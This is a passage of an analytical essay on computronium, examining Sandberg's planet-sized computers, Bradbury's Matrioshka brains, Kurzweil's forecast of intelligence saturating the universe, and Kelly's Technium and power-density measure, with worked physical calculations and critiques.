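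Heat is usually the tighter limit. If a sphere produces P watts per cubic meter and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T, its radius can be at most 3σT⁴/P, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67×10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴). A later post on Sandberg's blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates this limit at 3,600 K, about where molecular matter melts. Material that gave off as much heat as the processors of the time, 100 watts per cubic centimeter, could form a ball no more than 29 centimeters in radius. With the heat output of brain tissue, the limit is 2 kilometers. At 1,000 K, which the 1999 paper gives as a more likely maximum, the radii are 168 times smaller, so the ball of processors could be only about 1.7 millimeters in radius.

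The sphere can do far more computing in total if it runs slowly. The post assumes reversible logic in which cutting the speed to 3 percent cuts the heat a thousandfold. The sphere can then be a thousand times wider and hold a billion times as much material, so it does about 30 million times as much computing.

Coolant also helps, but its pipes take up space. In a sphere one kilometer in radius, with quantum-dot logic running at full speed, the pipes would fill more than 99 percent of the volume. At 3 percent of full speed, the computing material could fill 86 percent of the sphere.

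Sandberg's planet-sized design, which he calls Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometers and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. That is close to the largest possible size, since diamond would collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,800 kilometers. Fusion reactors outside the sphere supply the power. Nearly all the interior is wiring, and the processors form an outer layer 1,350 meters deep. Zeus runs at 4 K, where its surface can radiate just 10 billion watts more than it absorbs from space, which limits it to 2.6×10³² bit erasures per second.

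The skin has room for about 5×10²⁸ processing nodes of the size Sandberg specifies. (He prints 5×10³⁷, but that many would fill a volume hundreds of thousands of times larger than the sphere.) If each node performed one operation per picosecond, only about one operation in 200 million could erase a bit. Zeus would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible or be idle most of the time. The blog post similarly concludes that planet-sized computers in general will either be reversible or mostly store data.

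### Shells around a star

*Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes a computer made of microscopic components arranged in shells around a star, and named after Russian nesting dolls. Bradbury proposed it as an alternative to planet-sized computers, which he considered already obsolete. He thought a computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it ran on all of a star's power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

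Starlight powers the innermost shell, which computes and radiates its waste heat outward. That heat powers the next, cooler shell, and so on until the outermost shell radiates into space at a temperature not far above the background. Each shell consists of separate machines orbiting as close to the star as their material can withstand. Bradbury expected a different kind of computronium in each, from heat-resistant ceramics near the star to superconductors farther out. He thought radiators and cooling fluid would make up most of the mass, and the computers very little.

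In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) estimated that a single shell around a star might use about 30 percent of its energy, and nested shells 80 to 90 percent. He put the result at more than a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of the human population, a number that depends on how much computing a brain does.

With ideal engines, nested shells around a star can erase no more bits per second than a single shell at the temperature of the outermost one. Suppose that a power P flows outward from a star with a surface temperature of T₀, through shells at T₁, T₂ and so on. An ideal engine on the first shell turns a fraction 1 − T₁/T₀ of the power into work, which is enough for P/(k_B ln 2) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₀) erasures per second. All that work ends up as heat, so the full power P reaches the second shell, which adds P/(k_B ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁). When the shells are added up, the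 temperatures in the middle cancel out, so the total depends only on the star and the outermost shell. (The sum leaves out small corrections for the entropy of radiation.) In practice, nesting makes up for poor converters, lets each material operate at a temperature that suits it, and puts some of the processors close enough together to exchange messages quickly.

Wei Dai, another member of the list, objected that it made little sense to collect energy, compute and erase bits all in the same place. He proposed computing in a single cold sphere and sending unwanted bits to the edge of the civilization or to black holes for erasure. Bradbury liked the idea of using black holes, but replied that cooling the sphere below the temperature of space would take a great deal of energy, and that even at 50 to 100 K the radiators would be so large that they would slow communication. He conceded elsewhere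 that the best architecture depends on the size of the problem, and that a compact planet-sized machine may be quickest for some problems.

### Whether there is one computronium

That concession is close to Suzanne Gildert's objection to the whole idea. In *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"*, she argues that no arrangement of matter is best for every task. To update a million pixels that do not affect one another, a computer should have many small processors working at once. To find the hundredth term of a sequence in which each term is calculated from the one before, such as zₙ₊₁ = zₙ² + 3zₙ + 1, it needs one fast processor, and a thousand others would stand idle. A universal computer can run either program but may run one of them inefficiently, which Gildert compares to doing the weekly accounts on an abacus.

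The history of CAM-8 supports her, because the best computer for the work changed when the workload did. By Margolus's account, while he and Toffoli were building the machine, researchers found that simulating fluids as particles on a grid did not suit turbulent flows as well as they had hoped. Many moved to methods that used the arithmetic of conventional machines. Most of those with practical problems also already had a supercomputer and software they knew.

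A commenter at Futurismic objected that Gildert had the definition wrong and had ignored reversible and quantum computing. The commenter defined computronium as the densest computing system that anyone can build from matter. But density, like efficiency, depends on what one counts, and the densest memory is unlikely to be the densest processor. The definition works if it refers to the best arrangement for a stated workload. Computronium is then a family of materials, and the workload determines which one qualifies.

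Another reply is that the matter could rearrange itself into one large processor for the sequence and many small ones for the pixels. Gildert answers that the rearranging requires a program. The cleverer that program is, the longer it takes to run, and its author must know in advance what kinds of problem will come up. This objection seems too pessimistic for long jobs, since an hour of rearranging matters little before a century of work. Margolus's crystal avoids moving atoms by putting the irregularities into the program, but a circuit imitated in software generally runs slower than the same circuit built directly.

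Computronium can be the best possible computer for one job or a good computer for any job, but probably not both. There is therefore probably no single final state toward which all matter should go. The absorption argument requires only an arrangement that serves the intelligence better than the present one. Which arrangement is better depends on the workload, however, and for some workloads the present one might already be the best. In Gildert's example, a helium atom produces its own energy levels with far less material than a computer needs to simulate it.

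### The distance from present hardware

The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, using a test that solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The leaders in 2025, JEDI in Germany (June) and KAIROS in France (November), each performed about 73 billion operations per joule. AI chips perform many more operations per joule, largely because they use shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's specifications for the B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, list the following peak rates at 1,000 watts.

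| Hardware | Length of number | Operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEDI and KAIROS | 64 bits | 7.3×10¹⁰ | measured, whole machine |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 bits | 2.3×10¹² | specified peak, chip only |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 bits | 4.5×10¹² | specified peak, chip only |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 bits | 9×10¹² | specified peak, chip only |
| Merkle's rotary logic | not stated | 1.3×10²¹ | calculated, never built |

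If the figure for Merkle's design in *Back to the Future* refers to 64-bit numbers, the design would be about 17 billion times more efficient than KAIROS. The same figures imply around 20,000 gates per operation. A conventional computer that erased one bit at each gate, at the Landauer limit and room temperature, would be about 240,000 times more efficient than KAIROS. Only the remaining factor of 74,000 requires reversible logic. However, nobody knows how to get near the Landauer limit in a fast, reliable chip.

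Reversible hardware is at an early stage. In 1999 Bradbury believed that groups at MIT and the University of California, San Diego, were working on reversible versions of ordinary silicon chips. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a silicon test chip had recovered part of the energy its circuits would normally have turned into heat. Such chips save energy but need extra circuitry and run more slowly, so a company that is short of chips rather than power has little reason to want them.

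Several companies are also planning computers that orbit in sunlight, which is how the innermost shell of a Matrioshka brain would start. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites linked by lasers, with two prototypes due by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers.

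Heat and delay shape these plans as they do Sandberg's. A gigawatt data center in orbit would need nearly 3 square kilometers of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. Its radiator would have to cover at least 1.1 square kilometers, if both faces radiated at 300 K and no sunlight fell on them. Google's example cluster keeps 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer because the laser links have to be short to carry enough data. Light takes about 7 millionths of a second to cross such a cluster. In that time, a processor running at a billion cycles per second completes nearly 7,000 cycles.

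## Kurzweil's forecast that intelligence will fill the universe

Ray Kurzweil forecasts that intelligence will fill the solar system with computers and then spread through the universe. Google's cluster of 81 satellites would be a very small start. He expects that humans will spread this intelligence after merging with their machines. Absorption therefore comes early in his forecast, and he expects people to welcome it.

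### The six epochs

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into epochs. Each epoch uses the information processing of the previous one to produce something new. Physics and chemistry came first, then life and its DNA, then brains, then technology. Humanity is now in the fourth epoch.

The fifth epoch is the merger of brains and machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects it to begin when a program passes a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires it to converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He has predicted since 1999 that this will happen by 2029. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud that would work as extra layers of neurons. By 2045,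 these computers would have extended human minds many millions of times over, a change he calls the Singularity.

In the sixth epoch this enlarged intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computronium, which Kurzweil defines as "matter organized at the ultimate density of computation". In 2005 he wrote more loosely of reorganizing matter and energy to provide "an optimal level of computation". In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the science forum Edge, Kurzweil (2002) spoke of saturating "our corner of the universe" with intelligence.

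The forecast is much the same each time, but the 2024 definition is the narrowest. A definition that specifies an "optimal" level, by contrast, allows for an owner who is short of energy and wants cooler, slower hardware than the densest kind.

Kurzweil recognizes that computation has to be useful to count. He says a rock has plenty of mass, but the interactions among its particles are effectively random, as are most of those in a human body. He places humans about halfway between a rock and the ultimate small computer on a logarithmic scale. This comparison leads him to black holes as the best possible computers, and he doesn't propose anything for human bodies in that discussion.

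### From cheaper computing to a full solar system

The forecast starts from its best-supported part, the falling price of computing. Kurzweil estimates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing the 2024 book as it did in 2005. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of computers makes the next one easier to design. The trend is older than the microchip. In the Edge talk, he describes how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, by which time transistors were already used in radios and could replace them.

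Prices have fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected, though. In 2005 he said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year and that the pace was increasing. An 11,200-fold gain between 2005 and 2023 is one doubling every 16 months, the rate he now gives. Yearly doublings would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold.

Kurzweil projected that a thousand dollars, which bought about 10⁸ calculations per second in 2000, would buy 10⁶⁰ by 2100. At a steady 16 months per doubling, that would take until about 2230. A delay of 130 years is small on a cosmic scale, but his dates depend heavily on doubling times continuing to shorten.

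A harder problem is that the thousand dollars would have to pay for collecting as much matter as a large asteroid contains and converting all of it into a computer. Kurzweil multiplies his figure for 2100 by a "modest" budget of a trillion dollars and gets 10⁶⁹ calculations per second. He assumes that a kilogram of well-organized matter can perform 10⁴² per second, so the machine would weigh 10²⁷ kilograms. A thousand dollars' worth of it would weigh 10¹⁸ kilograms, as much as a rocky asteroid about 90 kilometers across.

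Chips became cheap mainly because manufacturers fitted more computing into the same amount of silicon, which Kurzweil calls inward growth. That gives no reason to expect mining to become cheap. Outward growth, meaning more chips, was only about 8.3 percent a year in the decade to 2004, but he expects it to speed up when inward growth nears its limits. To lower costs, he relies on molecular manufacturing, which he expected in the 2020s to make almost any product from inexpensive raw materials and information. If such machines could also copy themselves, mining an asteroid might become cheap, but nobody has built one.

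Even then, someone has to want the asteroid converted. Kurzweil writes that once computing reaches the limits of the solar system's matter and energy, "we will have no choice but to expand outward", but we could also stop. People buy more computing as it gets cheaper because they still have uses for it, and a trend in prices cannot show that those uses will never run out. In the Edge talk he says that wanting ever-greater horizons is the nature of intelligence and evolution, but that is a claim about motives, and the price data are not evidence for or against it.

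His estimate of the material also sounds smaller than it is. Kurzweil describes 10²⁷ kilograms as one twentieth of 1 percent of the matter in the solar system, but nearly all that matter is in the Sun. The machine would weigh as much as 170 Earths. By his own count, that is about six times all the matter outside the Sun that isn't hydrogen or helium. (He adds that the Sun "ultimately is also fair game".)

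Energy is a still tighter limit. With the Sun's whole output, a machine running at 10⁶⁹ operations per second at room temperature could erase a bit only once in about 10²² operations. Kurzweil accepts that computers on this scale would have to be reversible. He cites Sandberg's Zeus design in support and repeats its mistaken count of processing nodes.

Kurzweil thinks none of this has to destroy the Earth. He says engineers could arrange shells of computers around the Sun without affecting the sunlight that reaches the Earth, whose ecology "needs to be protected". He also estimates that using 0.01 percent of the universe's mass and energy would still give about 10⁸⁶ calculations per second, compared with 10⁹⁰ for all of it. An intelligence of that size, he says, could choose to avoid disrupting whatever natural processes it considered important.

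Kurzweil (2003) was less careful two years earlier, telling an interviewer in *The technology of universal intelligence* that the expanding intelligence would "convert and absorb into itself all the matter and energy that it encounters". This is as close as he comes to the absorption argument, but the intelligence he describes is humanity's own, and it absorbs the "dumb" matter around it.

### Beyond the solar system

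The explorers would be nanobots, self-replicating machines a few thousandths of a millimeter across. Kurzweil imagines swarms of many trillions of them traveling at close to the speed of light. A few would settle in another planetary system, find carbon and other elements, and build copies of themselves. They could carry their software or receive it by radio or laser. Once a colony existed, it could catch later arrivals that would otherwise fly past, but the first ones would have to slow down without help.

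At this point exponential growth has to end, unless something can travel faster than light. The volume of a sphere expanding at a constant speed grows as the cube of the time. After 100 years, the volume takes 26 more years to double, and after 1,000 years it takes 260. In 300 years, machines moving at the speed of light could reach perhaps half a million stars, out of about 100 billion in this galaxy.

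In 2002 Kurzweil estimated that intelligence would take 300 years to saturate the whole universe if the speed of light turned out not to be a limit. He multiplied computing capacity by a thousand every decade for thirty decades, which gives a factor of 10⁹⁰. This calculation assumes that matter becomes available as fast as the growth requires. By 2005 he had shortened the time to less than 200 years, on the same condition. If the speed of light is a limit, he says, saturation will take billions of years. In either case, he says the growth of computing "will hit a wall during the twenty-second century".

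Kurzweil's favored shortcut is a wormhole, a tunnel between distant regions of space that general relativity allows in theory. In 1988 the physicist Kip Thorne and two colleagues described how engineers might enlarge a subatomic wormhole, hold it open and carry one end away by ship. A trip to the star Vega, 25 light-years away, would take only three months for those aboard a ship moving at 99.995 percent of the speed of light, and someone looking through the wormhole from Earth would also see the ship arrive after three months. Holding the wormhole open would take more negative energy than anyone knows how to produce. Kurzweil says he would bet on some way around the speed of light, but he calls this speculation.

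### What merger leaves of the human part

The nanobots would carry no people. Kurzweil thinks sending biological humans to the stars would make no sense, because by late this century human civilization "will be nonbiological for all practical purposes", though he still counts it as human. In the 2024 book he says AI will be an extension of ourselves and not a competitor, whereas the roboticist Hans Moravec expects robots to be humanity's heirs.

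His own numbers make this hard to accept without argument. Kurzweil expects that when people first connect their brains to the cloud, the nonbiological part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, so the brain will supply less than 0.1 percent of the total. He put the ratio for the 2040s at billions to one, and in the Edge talk he suggested that eventually perhaps one part in a trillion would be biological. He also estimated there that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is one part in 10⁴³ of what a solar system running at 10⁶⁹ would perform.

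Greater capacity alone would not make the cloud the more important part of a person, but in this forecast the cloud also does the thinking, and much faster than the brain. Kurzweil puts neurons at several hundred cycles per second and digital hardware at several billion, so the machine part would run about ten million cycles for each one in the brain. Waiting for the brain before every decision would waste nearly all of that speed, so a system optimizing for efficiency would make most decisions alone.

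Kurzweil replies that no line separates the human from the machine. He asks whether someone is still human with a neural implant, with ten nanobots in the brain, or with 500 million. If the limit were 650 million, one more nanobot would supposedly make a person posthuman, which is absurd. The example shows that the boundary is vague, but not that the two ends of the range are alike, just as the lack of a precise moment of nightfall doesn't make midnight the same as noon.

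Kurzweil has a better reply in his account of what a person is. The particles of his body turn over almost completely every month, he says, and only the pattern continues. If he is right, what matters is whether the pattern survives the merger, not how much of the hardware it occupies. A pattern could survive as a tiny part of something enormous, but that doesn't settle whether it would stay in charge or who would own the hardware. Someone who did 99.9 percent of their thinking in a rented data center would have good reason to worry about its owner. The New Republic's review *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* complains that Kurzweil worries little about the states and rich individuals who would pay for replicating brains, and who might use the technology to entrench their own power.

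Kurzweil himself raises a version of the problem in an imaginary conversation in the 2005 book. Molly, a woman from 2004, asks whether the beings of the sixth epoch will regard biological humans as bacteria. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, assures her that he doesn't think of her that way. Molly's future self points out that George belongs only to the fifth epoch, so his answer doesn't settle the question. Molly then recalls seeing artistic patterns of mold and wiping them away.

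### Intelligence as an end in itself

An AI that wants computing power only as a means to another goal has a reason to stop building computers at some point. It would lose that reason if it wanted intelligence for its own sake. In 2003 an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether the expansion of intelligence was an end in itself. He answered that people would saturate the matter and energy around them with intelligence, "and I suppose you could say that's an end in itself". Two years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, he was less tentative, writing that the purpose of the universe is the same as the purpose of human lives, to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge.

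In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes how this could go wrong. He imagines an enormously wealthy society, full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious and so nobody enjoys the wealth. Competition might bring this about if minds without consciousness did the same work as conscious ones at lower cost.

Kurzweil would not want that outcome either. In the 2005 book he defines knowledge, such as music, art and science, as information that has meaning for conscious entities. By that definition, a universe of unconscious computers would contain no knowledge, however much it computed. He and Bostrom seem to agree about what is valuable, but they differ over how likely the computers are to have it.

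Kurzweil expects the saturated universe to "wake up". If engineers reproduced everything relevant in a human brain in another material, he asks, why wouldn't the result be conscious? In a conversation that Kurzweil prints, Bill Gates agrees that it would be, but expects a different type of consciousness. The argument is reasonable for copies of brains, but most of a universe full of computronium would be something else. Its designers would choose whatever arrangement worked best, and nobody knows whether that arrangement would have the features that make a brain conscious. Kurzweil also insists that no objective test can establish whether anything is conscious, so nobody could check whether the computronium was.

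He does offer a rule for such doubts in his 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic. If an entity might plausibly be conscious, it is safest to assume that it is, because otherwise we risk tormenting it. The rule is sensible for deciding how to treat an existing machine, but it is a bad guide to whether to replace conscious beings with machines, because the dangerous mistake there is to assume consciousness where there is none.

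### The silent sky

If a civilization can fill its surroundings with intelligence within a few centuries of inventing the computer, others should already have done it. Kurzweil starts from the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy use radio. It multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life arises. He gets 1,250,000 civilizations with generous fractions and 1.25 with cautious ones, and notes that humanity already accounts for one.

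If the generous figure is closer to the truth, the civilizations would have arisen at different times over billions of years, so most of those ahead of humanity would be ahead by millions of years or more. Their engineering should be conspicuous, yet astronomers have seen no sign of it. Some civilizations might have destroyed themselves or chosen to hide, but Kurzweil finds it incredible that all of them did. He concludes that humanity is probably "in the lead".

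Kurzweil's inference that civilizations are rare depends on his forecast that they expand. Let N be the number of civilizations old enough and near enough for us to see any large-scale engineering, and p the chance that any one of them builds on that scale. If they act independently, the chance of an empty sky is about e^(−Np). For a million civilizations, an empty sky is less than 5 percent likely unless p is below about three in a million. The silence is therefore evidence that Np is small, but it doesn't show which factor is responsible. Kurzweil takes it to be N. If it is p, civilizations are common but hardly any of them expand, which would count against his forecast that ours will. His point about billions of separate decisions doesn't rule this out, because a physical or economic obstacle would stop every civilization, whatever its members decided.

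Kurzweil admits that a random planet seems very unlikely to be first. He answers with an anthropic principle, which takes into account that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist. If humanity were not in the lead, he says, nobody would be here to discuss it. That follows only if an earlier civilization would have prevented humans from arising, presumably by taking the solar system for its own use. Kurzweil does suggest that aliens might come here for matter and energy, and he observes that the solar system "has not yet been turned into someone else's computer". But he also expects humanity's descendants to take care with natural processes, and an earlier civilization that took the same care could have left room for humans, which would undermine his argument.

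Silence is also weaker evidence about distant civilizations if they travel nearly as fast as light. A civilization that set out from a million light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive only about 10,000 years after the light from its departure. Until that light arrived, the sky in that direction would look empty.

The physicist Frank Tipler also concludes that intelligent life is rare, but he reasons from the universe's far future. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he argues that physics gives intelligence an important role near the end of the universe, and that if intelligent life were common, it would use up the universe's resources too soon. He concedes that evolutionary biology offers no evidence that intelligence should last that long. His argument for rarity therefore depends on accepting that physics gives intelligence this role.

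Astronomers can look for such engineering. A shell of machines around a star would dim the star's visible light and give off waste heat, which at 300 K is brightest in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers. In 2015 a team that included Jason Wright reported on about 100,000 galaxies observed by the infrared satellite WISE. None appeared to be turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat.

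Project Hephaistos, a search for partial shells around individual stars, examined about five million stars and in 2024 reported seven candidates, all small red dwarfs that appeared to emit extra infrared light. Radio astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven on the sky. They suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars supplied the extra light, and that such galaxies were common enough to explain all seven candidates. In 2025, sharper radio images of one of these sources pointed to a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its center.

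These searches are evidence against civilizations that use most of the light of a galaxy, or a large part of the light of a nearby star, and operate at warm temperatures. They would miss an outermost shell at 50 K, which shines mainly at wavelengths longer than WISE could detect. They would also miss a civilization that took 0.01 percent of what was available, as Kurzweil suggests humanity's descendants might.

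## Kelly's Technium and its measure of progress

In Kurzweil's forecast, intelligence spreads because people and their merged descendants want more of it. Kevin Kelly thinks technology has its own direction, which would persist even if people wanted something else. If he is right, technology might move toward efficiency without a dominant intelligence driving it. But Kelly measures that direction by the energy flowing through things, and a better computer often uses less energy.

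### A kingdom of inventions

Kelly explains in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that he coined the word "technium" because the existing words were too narrow. "Technology" can mean a single device, and "culture" leaves out the way inventions lead to further inventions. His Technium includes hardware, software, law, art and philosophical ideas, as well as the patent system that protects individual technologies. Kelly sees no reason to count a thousand lines of computer code but not a thousand lines of *Hamlet*, since minds produced both and both change how people behave.

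The technium's parts form one system because they need each other. For example, saws cut the handles for hammers, which pound the blades for saws. Kelly thinks there are now so many of these loops that the whole system has begun to act with some independence. He lists five signs of autonomy: self-repair, self-defense, self-maintenance, self-improvement and control over one's own goals. Communication networks can repair themselves but do not reproduce, and computer viruses reproduce but do not improve themselves. He concedes that no technology shows all five.

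Kelly calls the Technium a kingdom of life because he sees it as continuing what evolution began. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the history of life as a series of changes in how living things organize information, from molecules that copy themselves to cells, bodies and societies. Kelly adds language, writing, printing, the scientific method, mass production and global communication to the series. In *The Seventh Kingdom*, a post on his blog, The Technium, he describes technology as a body that ideas build, much as genes build an animal's body.

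Kelly also points out differences between technology and living things. The paleontologist Niles Eldredge, who collects cornets, compared 17 traits of his instruments much as he compares fossils. He found that instrument makers often revived old features or borrowed them from unrelated designs, whereas living things mostly inherit traits from their parents. Technologies also hardly ever die out. Kelly picked a page of farm tools from an 1894–95 mail-order catalog and found that he could still buy every item on it new.

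The absorption argument fits Kelly's Technium poorly, because the Technium still produces flint knives rather than clearing away its old parts to make room for better ones. But flint knives survive because hobbyists enjoy making them, so old technologies might not persist if the hobbyists were gone.

### What technology "wants"

Kelly does not think the Technium is conscious. By "wants" he means tendencies, such as a bacterium's tendency to drift toward food without knowing it needs any. He also describes PR2, a robot programmed to find a power outlet and plug itself in. If someone blocks its way, it turns around and looks for another route. Kelly says a person standing in its way can feel what it wants, though nobody would call it conscious.

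The Technium's tendencies come partly from feedback among its parts and partly from physics. In a blog version of the argument, also titled *What Technology Wants*, Kelly says any civilization in the galaxy that invents nuclear power will arrive at the same few workable designs. These shared designs are what he means by technology's agenda. To find it, he would compare the histories of continents that had little contact, look for trends in the evolution of life, and project technology's long-term trends forward.

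The historian David Nye, reviewing the book in American Scientist (2011), lists thirteen things that Kelly says technology wants to increase: efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialization, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability. Nye complains that Kelly sees no contradictions in the list, so there is no reason to think that efficiency would override the other twelve. Turning forests and people into one uniform material might make the Technium more efficient by some measure, but would also make it less diverse. Anyone who uses Kelly's claim about efficiency to argue for absorption has to explain why efficiency would outweigh diversity, freedom and mutualism.

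The blog version has a different list, which omits sentience and uses the heading "Efficiencies" for greater power density, beauty and a tendency "to engage all matter and energy". Kelly explains this tendency only as technology touching more and more of the planet's matter, which would include plowing a field, though the phrase could come from Kurzweil's sixth epoch.

### Nye's objection

Nye thinks technology has no wants. He says a tool is an inert object until people decide whether and how to use it. He finds the idea of the Technium so broad that it includes almost everything and therefore defines nothing. Kelly's list of tendencies seems arbitrary to him, and he says one could just as plausibly claim that technology wants to eliminate or dominate human beings. He also asks why, if the sequence of inventions is inevitable, the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas did not develop the wheel,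 and why the Japanese adopted the gun and then gave it up for several centuries.

Kelly's best answer is the one about nuclear power, because it doesn't depend on technology wanting anything and holds even if tools are as inert as Nye says. It requires only that physics and earlier inventions leave inventors with few workable options, so that people working separately tend to find the same ones. Several people have often invented the same device at nearly the same time, which supports this. The answer can also account for the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but they had little use for the idea because they had no draft animals to pull a cart. The gun is a harder case. Kelly could reply that it eventually came back, but that still allows for people refusing a technology for many generations.

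This defense supports a much weaker claim than the book's title makes. Limited options can explain why so many people invented the light bulb, but they do not show that technology as a whole is heading toward beauty or sentience. Kelly relies heavily on evolution to support these larger trends. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne objects that Kelly describes evolution as striving for outcomes such as complexity and beauty, which it does not do.

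Nye also worries that people who believe technology forces progress on them will see little point in regulating it. Kelly does say that nobody can stop new technologies from evolving, but he adds, in a passage from the book reproduced on organism.earth, that "the character of each technology is up to us." *Technophilia's Big Tent*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, interprets him as rejecting submission to inexorable trends. It also reports that he admires advocates of social control over technology, and names Nye as one of them.

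### Energy per gram

Kelly measures the long-term trend by power density, the energy that flows through a gram of matter each second. He takes his figures from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson and gives them in ergs. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.

| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | 10⁻¹ | 0.00001 |
| Star | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Earth | 10² | 0.01 |
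| Plants | 10³ | 0.1 |
| Animal body, gasoline engine | 10⁴ | 1 |
| Human brain | 10⁵ | 10 |
| Chevrolet car | 10⁶ | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| Jet fighter | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| Intel 8080 chip | 10¹⁰ | 1 million |
| Pentium chip | 10¹¹ | 10 million |

A star ranks so low because it is enormously heavy. Gram for gram, a sunflower handles more energy than the Sun. Kelly excludes bombs and flames because they burn themselves out, and he concludes that the chip is the most energetically active lasting thing in the known universe.

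Kelly thinks the table shows a direction because its rows roughly follow the sequence in which things appeared, with stars before plants and brains before chips. He explains this sequence by the expansion of the universe, which provides somewhere cold for heat to flow to. As energy flows there, it can build and maintain order, much as a falling stream can turn a mill. Kelly calls this growth of order "exotropy", the opposite of entropy. He counts galaxies, living things and technology as examples, so he traces technology's roots back to the Big Bang.

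In *From Slumber to the Fires of Computation*, Kelly tells this history through a hydrogen atom that drifts through space for billions of years, then joins a water molecule and spends a few hectic years in a living body. Technology can make the atom's existence even more hectic. Kelly imagines a time when every atom in the universe has been part of a thought at least once.

Kurzweil's saturated universe would require much more than Kelly's measure of progress does. Kelly counts atoms that take part only temporarily, so one that has spent a week in a human brain presumably counts already. He also expects only a tiny fraction of the Earth's atoms to go into chips, because "a bit of heavy-duty computation here and there" can guide the rest. If so, the Technium would have little need to turn the planet into computers.

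Kelly's comparison of a Pentium to a very slow nuclear explosion contains a large mistake. He says a one-megaton bomb releases 10¹⁷ ergs, which spread over a full second would give the same power density as the chip. A megaton is actually about 4×10²² ergs. With the bomb's weight unchanged, its power density over that second would be about 400,000 times the chip's, and the explosion would have to last nearly five days to match it.

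### Why a better computer can score lower

Power density measures the energy a computer uses, while computronium must deliver a lot of computation per joule or per gram. Suppose a chip weighs one gram, draws 100 watts and performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Its power density is 10⁹ ergs per second per gram. An engineer then redesigns it to do the same work on 50 watts. Operations per joule double, from 10¹² to 2×10¹², and operations per gram stay the same. But the power density falls by half, so the chip ranks lower on Kelly's scale.

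If the engineer then fits twice as many of the new circuits into the same gram, the chip draws 100 watts again and its power density returns to 10⁹. It scores the same as the first design on Kelly's scale, although it does twice as much computing per joule and per gram.

The general relation is

power density = (operations per second per gram) / (operations per joule).

Kelly's measure, power density, is therefore computing per gram divided by computing per joule, the two scores for computronium. It rises when designers fit more computing into each gram and falls when they make each operation use less energy. Kelly predicts on his blog that both power density and energy efficiency will increase, which can happen if computing per gram grows faster than computing per joule. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, reports that this has been the pattern so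 far. Each generation of computers used less power per transistor, but miniaturization increased the density of transistors faster than the power per transistor fell.

His figures for whole computers show how little the measure captures. He puts ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, at 6.4×10⁴ ergs per second per gram, and a MacBook from around 2014 at 2.8×10⁵, about four times as much. ENIAC performed around 5,000 additions per second on 50 kilowatts. If the MacBook performed a modest 10 billion operations per second on its 60 watts, it did more than a billion times as much computing per joule as ENIAC.

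The MacBook's figure is also hundreds of thousands of times lower than the one Kelly gives for a Pentium chip, because the result depends heavily on how much of the device's mass is counted. His 10¹¹ ergs per second per gram equals 10 kilowatts per gram, so a chip drawing 30 watts would have to weigh 3 milligrams. A thumbnail-sized piece of silicon half a millimeter thick weighs more than fifty times that, so the figure presumably counts only the thin layer that holds the circuits. The Earth's figure has the same problem. Chaisson says the planet absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Dividing that by the Earth's whole mass gives 2×10⁻⁴ ergs per second per gram, 500,000 times less than the figure in the table, so the table must leave out nearly all of the planet's mass.

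If power is divided by the mass of the whole machine, a laptop has about the same value as a brain, and a jet fighter has a far higher value than either. A half-kilogram hair dryer that draws 1,500 watts comes to 3×10⁷ erg per second per gram, which is higher than the value for a 747.

Some of the most ambitious proposed computers would score extremely low on Kelly's measure. Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth but gives off only 10 billion watts, or about 10⁻¹¹ ergs per second per gram, which is ten billion times less than a galaxy. Its score is low because it is cold and almost perfectly reversible, which also lets it compute so much with so little energy.

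Kelly sometimes uses "efficient" in nearly the opposite sense. In *The Cosmic Genesis of Technology*, he praises brains and laptops as efficient producers of entropy and argues that the device that produces the most entropy also builds the most order. His example is a heated cabin, where heat escapes faster through an open door than through the walls, and faster still through a generator installed in the wall. But the open door is a counterexample, since it produces entropy quickly and builds nothing. An intelligence that wanted computation would instead try to produce as little entropy as possible for each result.

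### What Chaisson claims for the measure

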